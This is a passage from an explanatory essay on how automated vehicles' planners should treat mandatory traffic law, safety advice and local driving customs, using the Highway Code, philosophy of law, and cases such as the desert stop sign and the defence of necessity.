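# Legal rules, safety guidelines and social norms in the decisions of automated vehicles

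## What kinds of rules govern driving?

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving for at least part of a journey, with no human watching the road. It shares the road with human drivers, who follow traffic laws passed by legislatures, safety advice published by government departments and professional bodies, and their own unwritten local customs. Engineers who build automated vehicles have to decide how much weight to give each of these, and what the vehicle should do when two of them conflict.

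The Highway Code, the official handbook for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, mixes legal rules with advice. For example, when a lane closes ahead for road works, white chevrons fill the area where the lane runs out. Under rule 130, in the chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers must not enter that area if its border is a solid white line, except in an emergency, and doing so is an offence. If the border is a broken line, they "should not" enter unless it is necessary and they can see that it is safe. Rule 134, on merging, only recommends that drivers merge in turn at very low speed, one car from each lane. *Road works, level crossings and tramways*, another chapter, includes a legal ban on exceeding the temporary speed limit and, a few lines later, advice not to switch lanes to overtake a queue.

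When a lane closes, some drivers leave a gap for exactly one car and expect the driver behind to do the same. Others treat anyone who drives to the end of the closing lane as a queue-jumper. In *Merge in turn*, the British motoring organisation the AA teases the "self-appointed traffic police" who straddle the white line to stop others passing. A driver therefore has to consider a law about lane markings, official advice about taking turns, and a custom that nearby drivers do not all share.

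### Three kinds of rule and four tests

A mandatory rule is a legal rule, such as the requirement to stop at a red light, whose breach is an offence or an infraction (the American term for a minor breach that brings a fine). A safety guideline is advice on driving safely, in a handbook or technical standard, whose breach is not in itself an offence. A social norm is an unwritten driving rule that people in a place follow and expect others to follow, such as taking turns at a merge.

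| Test | Mandatory rule | Safety guideline | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it? | Parliament, or ministers and local authorities with powers from a statute | Government departments, professional bodies, standards organisations | Nobody in particular; it grows out of repeated dealings between drivers |
| What follows from a breach? | A fine, penalty points, disqualification, sometimes prison | No penalty for the breach alone, though a court may treat it as evidence | A horn, a glare, a gap that closes |
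| Does it exist in writing? | Yes, in Acts, regulations and orders | Yes, in handbooks and standards | Not as a rule, though a handbook may describe it |
| How much does it vary by place? | It changes at a legal border, from a known date | Rather little | It can differ between neighbouring cities, and no sign marks the change |

The contrast between law and custom follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). She describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state formally establishes, specifying whom it binds and the penalty for disobeying. A social norm is much less specific. People usually cannot say when it began, and those who break it face ridicule or shunning rather than a fine.

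Laws, guidelines and customs vary by place in different ways. The default speed limit in built-up areas of Wales changed from 30 mph to 20 mph in September 2023, as recorded in the Highway Code's *Updates*, while England kept 30 mph. A vehicle can get the correct limit from a current map. Guidelines vary less between countries, because much of the advice is based on reaction times and braking distances, which do not change at a border. Customs are the hardest to learn. Bicchieri remarks in *The Grammar of Society* that newcomers to a country learn its unwritten prohibitions slowly and by trial and error, because when people follow a prohibition there is no behaviour to observe.

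The same manoeuvre can be governed by law in one country and by advice or custom in another. In Britain, merging in turn is advice and, to some extent, custom. In Germany, section 7(4) of the road traffic regulations (as printed by Forum Verlag) requires drivers in the continuing lane to let vehicles from the blocked lane in alternately, right before the road narrows. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that checks a vehicle's options against traffic rules, lists the "zipper merge" among American social norms. An engineer therefore cannot classify merging once and use that classification everywhere.

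### "MUST" and "should" in the Highway Code

The Highway Code is a good model because its wording distinguishes law from advice. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, "MUST" or "MUST NOT" in capitals signals a legal requirement, and a driver who disobeys it commits a criminal offence. "Should", "should not", "do" and "do not" signal advice. Each legal requirement carries an abbreviated reference to the legislation behind it. Readers need this reference because the Code is only a guide to the law, and the precise wording is in the Acts and regulations listed in the Highway Code's *Annex 4. The road user and the law*.

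A small difference in the situation can determine whether a driver is bound by law or only advised. Under rule H2 of the Highway Code, a driver MUST give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and should give way to one who is waiting to cross. Road markings often make the same distinction. Drivers MUST NOT enter a cycle lane with a solid white line during its hours of operation, and should keep out of one with a broken line unless entering it is unavoidable.

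Advice in the Code still has legal effects. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a failure to observe the Code does not by itself expose anyone to criminal proceedings, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability". ("Negative" here means "disprove".) A prosecutor can point to a very short following distance as evidence of careless driving. A driver sued by an injured pedestrian can point to the pedestrian's own failure to follow the Code. Neither argument is conclusive. In *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009), the Court of Appeal upheld a judge's decision to reject such an argument against three men hit by a car on a flyover.

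Section 38 also makes the Code more official than most advice. The Secretary of State revises it after consulting representative organisations and must lay most changes before both Houses of Parliament for forty days, and either House can block them. Changes that merely follow from a new statute skip this step. Because ministers and Parliament help make both law and advice in Britain, the consequences of a breach distinguish the two better than who made the rule. Custom differs from both because nobody enacted or published it. Variation by place is the weakest of the four tests, useful mostly as a warning that a rule may not hold in the next town.

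### When a custom is more than a habit

A social norm depends on people's expectations about each other, so a behaviour can be common among drivers without being a norm. Most drivers switch on their wipers when it rains, but each of them would do so on an empty road. Bicchieri gives the example of tooth-brushing, which people do every morning whether or not they expect anyone else to. This makes it difficult to learn norms from recordings of traffic, because cameras capture drivers' behaviour but not what they expect of each other.

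The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of mutual expectation in his book *Convention* (1969), whose main definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). He started from coordination problems, in which people do well by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Suppose two oncoming drivers each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Neither side of the road is better in itself, so each driver wants to keep to whichever side the other does.

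For Lewis, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a recurring problem of this sort. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also wants full conformity, provided that at least all but one conform, and there is another possible regularity that everyone would have wanted all to follow on the same condition. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the left in Britain fits the definition well. No driver has a reason to deviate when the others drive on the left, and driving on the right would have worked just as well.

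Merging is harder because the drivers' interests partly conflict. Everyone gets through faster if they alternate, but each driver would gain a little by pushing in. Bicchieri thinks social norms arise in mixed-motive situations like this one, and that a norm changes the game people are playing. The table adapts her two-person example to a merge.

| What the two drivers do | How they rank it without a norm | How they rank it with a norm |
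|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | Second best for both | Best for both |
| One pushes in, the other yields | Best for the one who pushes in, worst for the other | Third best for the one who pushes in, worst for the other |
| Both push in | Third best for both | Second best for both |

Without a norm, each driver does better by pushing in, whatever the other does. Pushing in brings the best result instead of the second best if the other driver takes turns, and the third best instead of the worst if the other driver also pushes in. So both push in and end up worse off than if they had taken turns. With a norm of taking turns, other drivers honk and close gaps against anyone who pushes in past a driver willing to take turns, so pushing in then brings only the third-best result. Taking turns becomes the better reply to a driver who takes turns, but pushing in is still better against a driver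 who pushes in. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one the drivers reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

Bicchieri sets four conditions for a social norm, each necessary and together sufficient. For taking turns at a merge to be a social norm, enough drivers must know the rule and know that it applies where a lane closes (contingency). They must expect enough others to take turns (empirical expectations) and believe that those others think they, too, ought to take turns (normative expectations). They must also prefer to take turns on condition that these expectations hold (conditional preferences).

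Philosophers disagree about how many people must follow a convention or norm for it to exist. Lewis's main definition requires everyone to conform, though he went on to allow occasional exceptions. Critics such as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert object that a convention can survive when few people keep it. A British queue in which some drivers take turns and others block the lane would fail Lewis's strict test. Bicchieri's account allows the norm to exist on one stretch of road and not on another, which seems closer to what drivers encounter.

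Bicchieri's distinction between norms and conventions fits driving less well. She holds that breaking a convention mainly hurts the person who breaks it, while breaking a norm leaves others worse off. Yet a driver on the wrong side of the road endangers all oncoming traffic. She allows that people may penalize breaches of a convention that hurt the other party. Traffic law does this on a large scale, and keeping left is both a convention and a mandatory rule.

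### Cases that fit badly

Some mandatory rules give drivers little specific guidance. American speed laws often require a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions. Under the British *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives without due care and attention if, and only if, their driving falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver". Section 1 of the German *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013) requires everyone in traffic to show constant caution and mutual consideration. These rules count as laws because breaching them has legal consequences, but they are difficult to implement in software because they specify no numbers or manoeuvres.

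Vague laws also give advice indirect legal force. The Highway Code says only that drivers "should" leave a two-second gap on fast roads, but the police take action against tailgating as careless or dangerous driving. A driver who follows half a second behind another vehicle has probably broken the law, even though no law sets a minimum gap in seconds.

Driving handbooks contain both law and advice, so a rule's presence in one does not show which kind it is. Cai and colleagues took from a Massachusetts driving manual the statement that a driver may pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. The manual is full of advice, but this statement reports what the law permits. A rule's wording can also mislead. Under rule 141 of the Highway Code, drivers "should not" use a bus lane during its hours of operation, which sounds like advice, but British councils send penalty notices to drivers who do.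 Judges can also blur the distinction, as when the Court of Appeal in *Starks v Chief Constable of Hertfordshire* described drivers as "required by" paragraph 184 of the Code, which is advice, to adjust their speed and position at roundabouts.

Customs can conflict with safety guidelines or with the law. Many British drivers flash their headlights to mean "after you", but the Highway Code advises drivers to flash only to let others know they are there (rule 110) and not to take a flash as an invitation to proceed (rule 111). Other customs break the law. Bicchieri's example is the bribery of officials, which may be widespread and tolerated even in a country that outlaws it. The obvious parallel on the road is traffic that routinely exceeds the speed limit. Speeding is illegal whether or not it is a social norm, which again depends on expectations. If each driver speeds to save time and would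 do so even if others didn't, it is a shared habit. If drivers also crowd and honk at anyone who keeps to the limit, they are enforcing a norm.

### Safety as an aim and safety guidelines

"Safety" can refer to the aim of avoiding harm or to safety guidelines, which are advisory rules that serve that aim. Mandatory rules, such as the requirement to stop at red lights, serve it too. Some of the Code's advice serves other aims. For example, drivers who expect to be stationary for more than a couple of minutes should generally switch off the engine to reduce emissions and noise.

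Bicchieri classes the rule against harming others without reason as a moral norm, one that people hold to regardless of what others do, so the aim is not a social norm either. Drivers can fairly excuse not taking turns at a merge by saying that nobody else there does, but they can't excuse hitting cyclists by saying that everybody else does.

A driver can fall short of a guideline and still serve its aim. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a two-second gap is about 63 metres long. If another car pulls into that gap, the driver behind has less than the recommended distance. Braking hard would restore the gap soonest but might cause a rear-end crash. Easing off over several seconds is usually less dangerous, although it leaves the guideline unmet for longer.

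Cai and colleagues, by contrast, include the guidelines in their definition of safety. Their system marks an action "compliant" if it breaks no mandatory rule, and "safe" if it also follows every applicable guideline. It classed accelerating towards an empty pedestrian crossing as compliant but not safe. That verdict is sensible, but it records a departure from advice and doesn't estimate how likely the car is to hit someone. A person who argues that safety should outrank traffic law may mean either following guidelines or avoiding collisions. Breaking a law to avoid a collision is far easier to defend than breaking one to keep a two-second gap.

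### How a planner chooses

The planner is the part of the vehicle's software that chooses its path and speed. Other modules estimate where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and where other road users are likely to go in the next few seconds. The planner uses these estimates to compare trajectories, which are possible paths with a speed at each point. At the lane closure, one trajectory might brake and join the queue immediately, another might run to the end of the lane and take its turn, and a third might cut across the chevrons to get ahead. The planner discards any trajectory that the vehicle cannot physically follow or that would end in a collision. It scores the rest on factors such as distance from other road users, rules broken, smoothness and progress, and sends the best one to the controls. It repeats this process several times a second with fresh information. Some designs divide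 the work, such as the system of Cai and colleagues, which takes between 0.67 and 2 seconds to choose among a few named actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, and leaves the trajectory to faster modules. In either design, a traffic rule can work as a filter that removes every option that breaks it, or as a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

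## Why should a vehicle treat law, advice and custom differently?

An engineer who programs a traffic law as a filter and a custom as a small penalty gives the law special status. That choice needs a defence, because following safety advice may prevent more crashes than obeying a parking regulation, and ignoring a local custom can cause more confusion than exceeding the speed limit by two miles an hour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a law, simply by being a law, gives people a moral reason to obey it, and one of their standard examples involves driving.

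### The stop sign in the desert

Late at night, a driver reaches a stop sign at a desert crossing. She can see a long way in every direction, nobody is coming, and nobody will find out what she does. Is it wrong for her to drive through without stopping? The philosopher M. B. E. Smith discussed a case like this in *Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?* (1973). Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, uses a red light instead and calls the case a staple of the literature.

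A prima facie obligation holds unless another consideration outweighs it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on Smith's article, he accepted that people sometimes have an obligation to obey a particular law on a particular occasion. One example is the law on which side of the road to use, because it solves a coordination problem. He denied that every law carries a "generic" obligation to obey it, whatever its effects. The desert stop sign isolates that generic obligation, since stopping there achieves nothing except compliance.

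Most philosophers historically believed in a moral obligation to obey the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003). Opinion has since moved a long way towards Smith's view. In *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, Flanigan quotes another philosopher who suspects there may now be a consensus that no such obligation exists. Flanigan disagrees and argues that people very often do have moral reasons to obey the law because it is the law. Crowe (2019), in *Coercion and the Prima Facie Duty to Obey the Law*, defends at least a weak duty to obey if the legal system is minimally effective and just.

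The dispute matters for driving because many traffic offences are harmless on a given occasion. Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them. Parking at a bus stop when no bus is due for hours is the second kind, if it is wrong at all. The distinction applies better to individual acts than to rules, because a single rule can cover both kinds of act. Driving past a stop sign into the path of a cyclist would be wrong even if the sign weren't there, while driving past it at an empty crossing breaks the same rule and hurts no one.

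The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, wrote that he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrained from murder out of respect for the law. Decent people refrain because of what murder does to the victim, with or without a statute. The same is true of the most serious things a car can do. Engineers should make a car steer around pedestrians because hitting them injures or kills them, whether or not a statute requires it. So any case for giving the law a special place in the software has to rest on acts that would be harmless or debatable without the law.

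### Drivers who treat laws as guidelines

Human drivers make exceptions to traffic laws. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton observed that people "tend to treat these laws as guidelines", meaning flexible rules rather than safety advice. Drivers roll through stop signs, cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, and use the shoulder to get round a car that is waiting to turn left. On American highways they commonly exceed the speed limit, and would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles an hour over. Gerdes and Thornton concluded that drivers treat a traffic law as a cost. A driver picks a speed, for example, by weighing a quicker journey against the likelihood and price of a ticket.

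Gerdes and Thornton proposed making collision avoidance a constraint that no gain in comfort or speed could override in normal operation. If the car could not avoid every collision, it would protect pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. They considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth rule below these, but suggested treating it as a cost to weigh against mobility and traffic flow.

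In a simulation, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder met an obstacle blocking its lane. When the engineers made the lane boundaries absolute, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which made the obstruction bigger for following traffic. When they gave crossing the boundary in a passing zone a modest penalty instead, the car overtook on the left if there was no oncoming traffic. Where overtaking was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder.

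The simulation is a good argument against programming a car never to cross a painted line. It is a weaker argument for letting the car weigh traffic law against other goals, because the law may already permit the manoeuvre. Gerdes later took a stricter view in work with colleagues at Ford. Their paper, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), argues against treating the traffic code as one consideration among many, because the code's wording and court decisions already supply much of the flexibility that drivers need. If a code bans crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid an obstruction, the software may count a double-parked van as an obstruction and go round it legally. Where a rule is explicit and has no such exception, the paper requires the car to comply, even if human drivers routinely don't.

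### When a rule replaces a driver's own judgement

Raz rejected a general duty to obey the law but thought particular laws could have authority over particular people. On his account, an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people it instructs. Its authority is legitimate to the extent that those people act better on these reasons by following the instructions than by judging for themselves. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me* quotes Raz as writing that an authority's decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

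A highway authority puts up a stop sign because drivers at that crossing might hit someone. A driver who accepts its authority stops even if the road looks clear, instead of adding the sign to the risk of a collision and weighing both against the delay. A filter in a planner works in roughly this way because it rules options out, whereas a penalty is weighed against other considerations. The sign replaces only the reasons behind it, so the driver can still weigh a different sort of reason, such as a badly injured passenger.

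Raz describes two common sources of this authority. One is expertise. A worker whose tools could injure passers-by should follow the government's safety regulations if the government's experts know the dangers better. Raz puts standards of safe driving in the same group. The other source is coordination. When everyone lights barbecues at a beauty spot, one person who refrains does nothing to protect it. Once a ban gives people reason to expect that others will stop, refraining does some good, so the ban creates an obligation that did not exist before.

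Neither source gives much support to stopping in the desert. Raz says that the world's leading expert on pharmaceuticals is not bound by the law's judgement about their safety, and a car company might make a similar claim about its sensors. The official who approved the stop sign knew about the sight lines and perhaps the crash history, but could not know whether anyone would be there tonight. Raz also points out that lawmakers simplify rules so people can understand them and police can enforce them. "Stop every time" is a simplification of "stop whenever somebody might be coming", and in his view a person may sometimes have no reason to follow the simplified version.

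Expertise and coordination also fail to separate law from advice and custom. Official advice to keep a two-second gap draws on the same sort of expertise as a speed limit, so a car has the same sort of reason to defer to it. Coordination depends on what people do. Raz imagines a law that sets up a scheme against river pollution. If everyone follows the scheme ten years later, there is reason to join in, but if everyone has forgotten it, complying alone is pointless. He concludes that the reason lies in the practice and not in the law, which comes close to saying that drivers have as much reason to follow a widely followed custom as a widely followed statute.

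### Who decides that a breach is harmless?

The argument from democracy is about who should settle disagreements. In *The Moral Obligation to Obey Law*, Tunick asks if the state, rather than each individual, should decide whether a forbidden act is harmless. Most people seem to think they should follow the state's decision. Tunick cites a study by the psychologist Tom Tyler in which 82 per cent of 1,575 people agreed that one should obey even laws one disagrees with.

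Klosko's reason for this attitude is that people disagree about what is fair and about how much behaviour the law should regulate, and they need a fair democratic procedure to settle the matter if they are to treat each other as equals. Each person then makes what Klosko calls an epistemic sacrifice by setting aside a personal view and acting on the public one. This could explain why a driver might feel that she should stop at the light in the desert even if she sees no point in it. Klosko calls the example a close case and does not claim that the feeling is decisive. He would probably let a driver run the light to get an accident victim to hospital.

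The philosopher Laura Valentini gives a different explanation, in which law and custom differ little. In *When in Rome, Do as the Romans Do* (2016), Valentini writes that she dutifully queues for the bus in England, although the idea would not occur to her in Italy. Klosko reports that in her later work, she argues that people should respect norms to which others are deeply committed, if the norms are morally permissible and following them is only a small burden. On this view, an obligation to obey the law is the same kind of thing as an obligation to queue, and may be just as weak. Klosko objects that when people think about laws, they think of the services a tax pays for or the environment a pollution rule protects, and seldom of their neighbours' commitment to the rule.

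Klosko's account does distinguish the three kinds of rule. Nobody enacted customs, so drivers who dislike one cannot vote to repeal it. Safety advice may come from a government that answers to voters, but the government chose to issue it as advice. A company that treated every "should" in the Highway Code as a "MUST" would override the government's decision, just as it would by ignoring the "MUSTs".

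The democratic argument is weaker for a lone driver than for a company. Raz answers the related argument from fairness by saying that a harmless breach takes nothing from anyone, so it cannot be unfair to those who comply. The University of Hong Kong's *Theory of Compliance*, course notes that discuss Smith's position, makes a similar point about jaywalking in the middle of the night. The notes apply the charge of unfairness only to people such as the businessman who insists on strict legality when it protects his own interests but favours arbitrary government action against others. A robotaxi company could come close to doing the same. Its cars cross junctions safely because other people stop at red lights, and it will cite the traffic code against anyone who hits them, so it can hardly claim that the code is optional for its own cars.

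### Can other road users predict the car?

Pedestrians and drivers cannot inspect a car's software, but they can learn the traffic laws and expect the car to follow them. Some people connect lawbreaking with unpredictability. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) includes one person's complaint that driverless cars are "erratic, unpredictable, and at times in violation of traffic laws". Another person describes cars that signal one way and go the other, or fail to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks. These complaints don't show how often such things happen, and people with good experiences had less reason to write.

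However, people's expectations depend on how others usually drive, which can differ from the law. Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for the other cars to stop completely, while the human drivers kept rolling. Tunick describes Californian freeways when the limit was 55 mph. Traffic averaged 67 mph and nearly three-quarters of drivers exceeded the limit, so a car travelling at exactly 55 would have surprised the driver coming up behind it. Some drivers who would otherwise have obeyed the limit thought it safer to keep up with the rest.

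A vehicle is therefore more predictable if it follows the law where most drivers obey it and custom where most do not. Predictability also favours the law as a default, because newcomers can learn it in advance more easily than custom. On an empty desert road, predictability matters only if the sensors have missed someone.

### Machine error across a whole fleet

The driver in the philosophers' example is certain that the crossing is empty, but an automated vehicle can only estimate that it is. Gerdes and Thornton note that its sensors cover all directions at once and probably see objects in the dark better than a person does, but that software still misclassifies some of what they detect. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect a cyclist without lights.

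Raz argues that human fallibility favours obedience only if lawmakers make fewer mistakes than the people who must obey them, across all the matters the law would cover. He was answering the legal philosopher John Finnis, who had argued that farmers who wrongly think it acceptable to pollute a river will still do the right thing if they feel bound by the law. Similarly, a car's software may be better than any official at detecting whether a cyclist is approaching a crossing now, while a highway authority with years of crash records may know better how often drivers misjudge that crossing. Machine error is therefore a reason for caution wherever the software could be wrong, and it supports following good safety advice as much as obeying the law.

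Risks and time savings too small for a single passenger to notice add up across a fleet. Suppose a company's cars reach a million stop signs a year where the software detects no one, and the software has overlooked someone at one in ten thousand of them. If the cars never stop, they drive through a hundred crossings where someone is present, although most of those encounters will not end in a crash. If they always stop, and each stop takes four seconds, passengers lose about 1,100 hours.

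If all cars drive themselves, an engineer's decision settles how every car behaves. As the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich writes in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (World Economic Forum, 2018), "Algorithms become policy." Scale by itself does not show that the policy should be to obey the law, since it multiplies the hours lost at pointless stops as well as the dangers. But it does change who ought to choose the policy. Weighing a hundred hazards against 1,100 hours is the sort of decision that a transport department makes for a whole population. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich argues that a city or a society needs to agree on the answers to such questions.

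D'Amato and colleagues add a practical reason. If automated vehicles comply with the traffic code, a change in the code changes how they drive. When Wales lowered its default limit in built-up areas to 20 mph, a fleet programmed to obey limits could have slowed down on the first day. A fleet programmed to weigh a penalty for speeding against other goals would have slowed only as much as the company's chosen penalty made it. This argument is specific to law, because nobody can change a custom by passing a regulation. However, if officials once set a limit of 55 mph expecting traffic to flow at 65, strict compliance would make traffic slower than they intended, at least until they revised the limit.

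### Four positions at the empty crossing

These arguments lead to different instructions for a car. The table applies four positions to the desert stop sign, assuming the sensors report an empty crossing and a clear view.

| Position | What the car does | What could change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Law first | Stops completely | A different law, or the removal of the sign |
| Harm avoidance first, then law | Stops completely | An imminent collision that the car could avoid only by not stopping |
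| The law as enforced and practised | Slows and rolls through, or barely slows | A police campaign, or stricter local habits |
| No ranking of kinds, only reasons to weigh | Probably drives through with care | A poorer view, less reliable sensors, or a greater weight on obedience |

The easiest position to state is that the law comes first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law, and that Gerdes and his Ford colleagues began their work by asking whether this policy applied to automated driving. Taken literally, the policy would stop a car from crossing a solid line to save a pedestrian. Its defenders can reply that the law allows exceptions in emergencies, which brings them close to the next position.

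A car that puts harm avoidance first obeys the law unless obeying it would cause harm. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation*, describe a pedestrian in Italy who steps into the road away from any crossing. The driver can miss the pedestrian only by moving into the emergency lane, which Italian law reserves for emergency stops. They hold that norms protecting life should always outrank traffic conventions, whichever ethical theory one prefers. At the desert crossing no life is in danger, so the convention still applies and the car stops.

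This position depends on a narrow definition of harm. Stopping slightly raises the chance that someone will run into the back of the car and slightly lowers the chance of a collision in the crossing. If the planner ranked every such difference above the law, the law would hardly ever affect its choice, because one option is nearly always a little safer than another. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a breach only to prevent or lessen an imminent collision that the car cannot avoid legally, and only if the breach does not violate the car's duty of care to another road user.

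Following the law as enforced and practised helps a vehicle fit in with other traffic. But enforcement and practice can lead to different behaviour. Human drivers might roll slowly through the desert crossing out of habit, while a car that responded only to the chance of a ticket would not slow down for the sign at all. Lax enforcement is also not dependable. D'Amato and colleagues cite *State v. Clancey*, in which a Florida court held that parking more than twelve inches from the kerb gave police sufficient grounds to stop a driver. As fleets grow, their own driving also becomes a large part of the practice they are supposed to copy, so a company could make its habits acceptable simply by putting enough cars on the road.

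Smith's and Raz's views most naturally support weighing reasons without ranking the kinds of rule. At a truly empty crossing, there is no reason left to stop, so saving a few seconds justifies driving on. But if Crowe is right that there is even a weak duty to obey the law, the planner has to weigh that duty against four seconds of a passenger's time, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this. Engineers would have to choose a numerical weight for the duty, which would determine what the car did at every similar crossing.

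Of the four, harm avoidance followed by law has the best support from the arguments above, if "harm" means something like an imminent collision. It puts protecting people ahead of the traffic code, as Raz's remark about murder suggests it should, and lets the public decide the explicit rules about harmless acts. Its drawback is that a vehicle will sometimes stop in the desert when stopping serves no purpose.

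### From a driver's excuse to a company's policy

Someone who drives through the desert stop sign has a fairly good excuse. Tunick examines a similar case, in which a runner he calls Jane passes a "No Trespassing" sign to follow a trail across private land. He argues that she does not act badly, for reasons specific to her situation: few people go there, hardly anyone sees her, she does no damage, and she is unlikely to inspire many others. He grants that it could make a difference if large numbers followed her.

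Most of these reasons do not apply to a company that programs its cars to ignore stop signs at empty crossings. Its decision covers every such crossing its cars reach, and their sensors may record each breach. Competitors may copy the policy, and so may human drivers who see the cars roll through. Nor can the company say it was in a hurry or briefly distracted. Glavaničová and Pascucci stress that there is always a human behind an automated vehicle, and here those humans are engineers and managers with months to think. They also have a financial interest in the decision, because a quicker trip leaves more time for the next paying passenger. Raz's observation that temptation and bias distort human judgement applies with some force to people who decide how much weight a car gives to breaking a rule and who profit when that weight is low.

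The company could fairly reply that software can apply an exception far more carefully than a person can. The engineers could let the car pass without stopping only if it has a clear view for 300 metres each way, detects nothing moving and is travelling below 10 mph, which would be safer than the rolling stops people make every day. But writing a general exception with conditions is the job of a legislature or highway authority, and here the company would have granted the exception to itself.

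Excuses that depend on danger transfer better from human drivers to automated vehicles. If driving at the legal limit in much faster traffic raises the risk of a crash, it does so whether a person or a computer is driving. Gerdes and Thornton report that Google programmed its cars to exceed the posted limit when doing so increased safety, but they found the idea of a robot that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling". D'Amato and colleagues answer that the habits of other drivers are no legal defence for breaking an absolute speed limit.

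One recommendation is that developers raise with regulators any rules that seem to hold up traffic without making anyone safer. A single driver who thinks a stop sign is pointless is unlikely to get it changed, but a company with records of thousands of uneventful stops at the same crossing can ask the highway authority to replace it with a yield sign. If the authority agreed, human drivers could legally keep moving too.

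## When may a vehicle break a mandatory rule?

Persuading a highway authority to change a rule can take years, but a car that comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane has only a few seconds to respond. If the line to its right is solid, its engineers must already have decided whether the car may cross it. They should first check the wording of the rule, because the law permits a good deal of driving that looks illegal.

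### Exceptions and justified breaches

An exception is a condition, in the text of a rule or in a court's reading of it, under which the rule does not apply, so a driver who relies on one has not broken the rule. In a justified breach, the rule applies and the driver breaks it, but for a reason strong enough to excuse or permit the breach. The driver must give that reason to escape blame.

In Britain, the rule against crossing a solid white centre line has an exception that covers the parked van. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, which the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency reprints in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, says that where a road has double white lines down the middle and the nearer one is solid, drivers MUST NOT cross or straddle it, unless it is safe and they need to reach adjoining premises or a side road. They may also cross it if necessary, "provided the road is clear",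 to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. Rule 165, in the chapter *Using the road*, bans overtaking across such a line but refers readers back to rule 129. The regulations behind the Code add a few more exceptions, such as avoiding an accident and obeying a constable in uniform.

A car that crosses the line to pass the van has therefore obeyed the law, though a passenger who learned never to cross a solid line may think otherwise. Its software still has to establish that the van is stationary, that the car cannot pass within its own lane, and that the road is clear for long enough. If passing the van means driving 40 metres on the wrong side at 15 mph, the manoeuvre takes six seconds, during which an oncoming car at 60 mph covers 160 metres. The sensors therefore need a clear view of about 200 metres. Highway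 authorities tend to paint double lines at bends and crests, where the view is shorter than that, so the car has to wait there.

Whether the exception applies depends on small details. A car may cross the line to overtake a cyclist doing 9 mph but not one doing 12 mph. Few drivers could tell these speeds apart by eye, but an automated vehicle can measure them. The requirement that crossing be "necessary" is harder to program. A car queuing at traffic lights is also a stationary vehicle, but hardly anyone would call it necessary to overtake the whole queue on the wrong side of the road.

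Courts also recognize exceptions. Texas requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical", and in *Leming v. Texas* (2016) the state's highest criminal court explained that leaving the lane is no offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. D'Amato and colleagues think an engineer can safely extend this to pedestrians and other fallen objects. That seems reasonable, but the ruling applies only in Texas, and most traffic rules have no such ruling because very few drivers appeal their tickets.

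Some statutes fall between an exception and a justified breach. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) quotes section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which makes it an offence to drive on a footpath without lawful authority. Under subsection (4), a court must not convict a driver who proves that the vehicle was driven "in contravention of this section" to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The driver has still broken the rule, but is not convicted. Courts have said very little about what counts as an emergency.

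### Necessity

Suppose a car is crossing a junction at the 30 mph limit when a lorry runs a red light from the side. Braking would leave the car in the lorry's path, while accelerating to 38 mph would get it clear. British law exempts the emergency services from speed limits when they are on emergency business, but not ordinary cars. The limit is also absolute in some American states.

D'Amato and colleagues consider a case much like this one and conclude that the car may speed up. They rely on the defence of necessity, in which defendants admit breaking the law but argue that they had no reasonable alternative. In *People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

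Florida's standard jury instructions list the conditions for the defence. The defendant must reasonably have believed there was an emergency that he or she had not intentionally caused. The emergency must have threatened real, imminent and significant harm to the defendant or someone else. Committing the offence must have been the only reasonable way to avoid that harm, and the defendant must have committed it for that purpose. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused.

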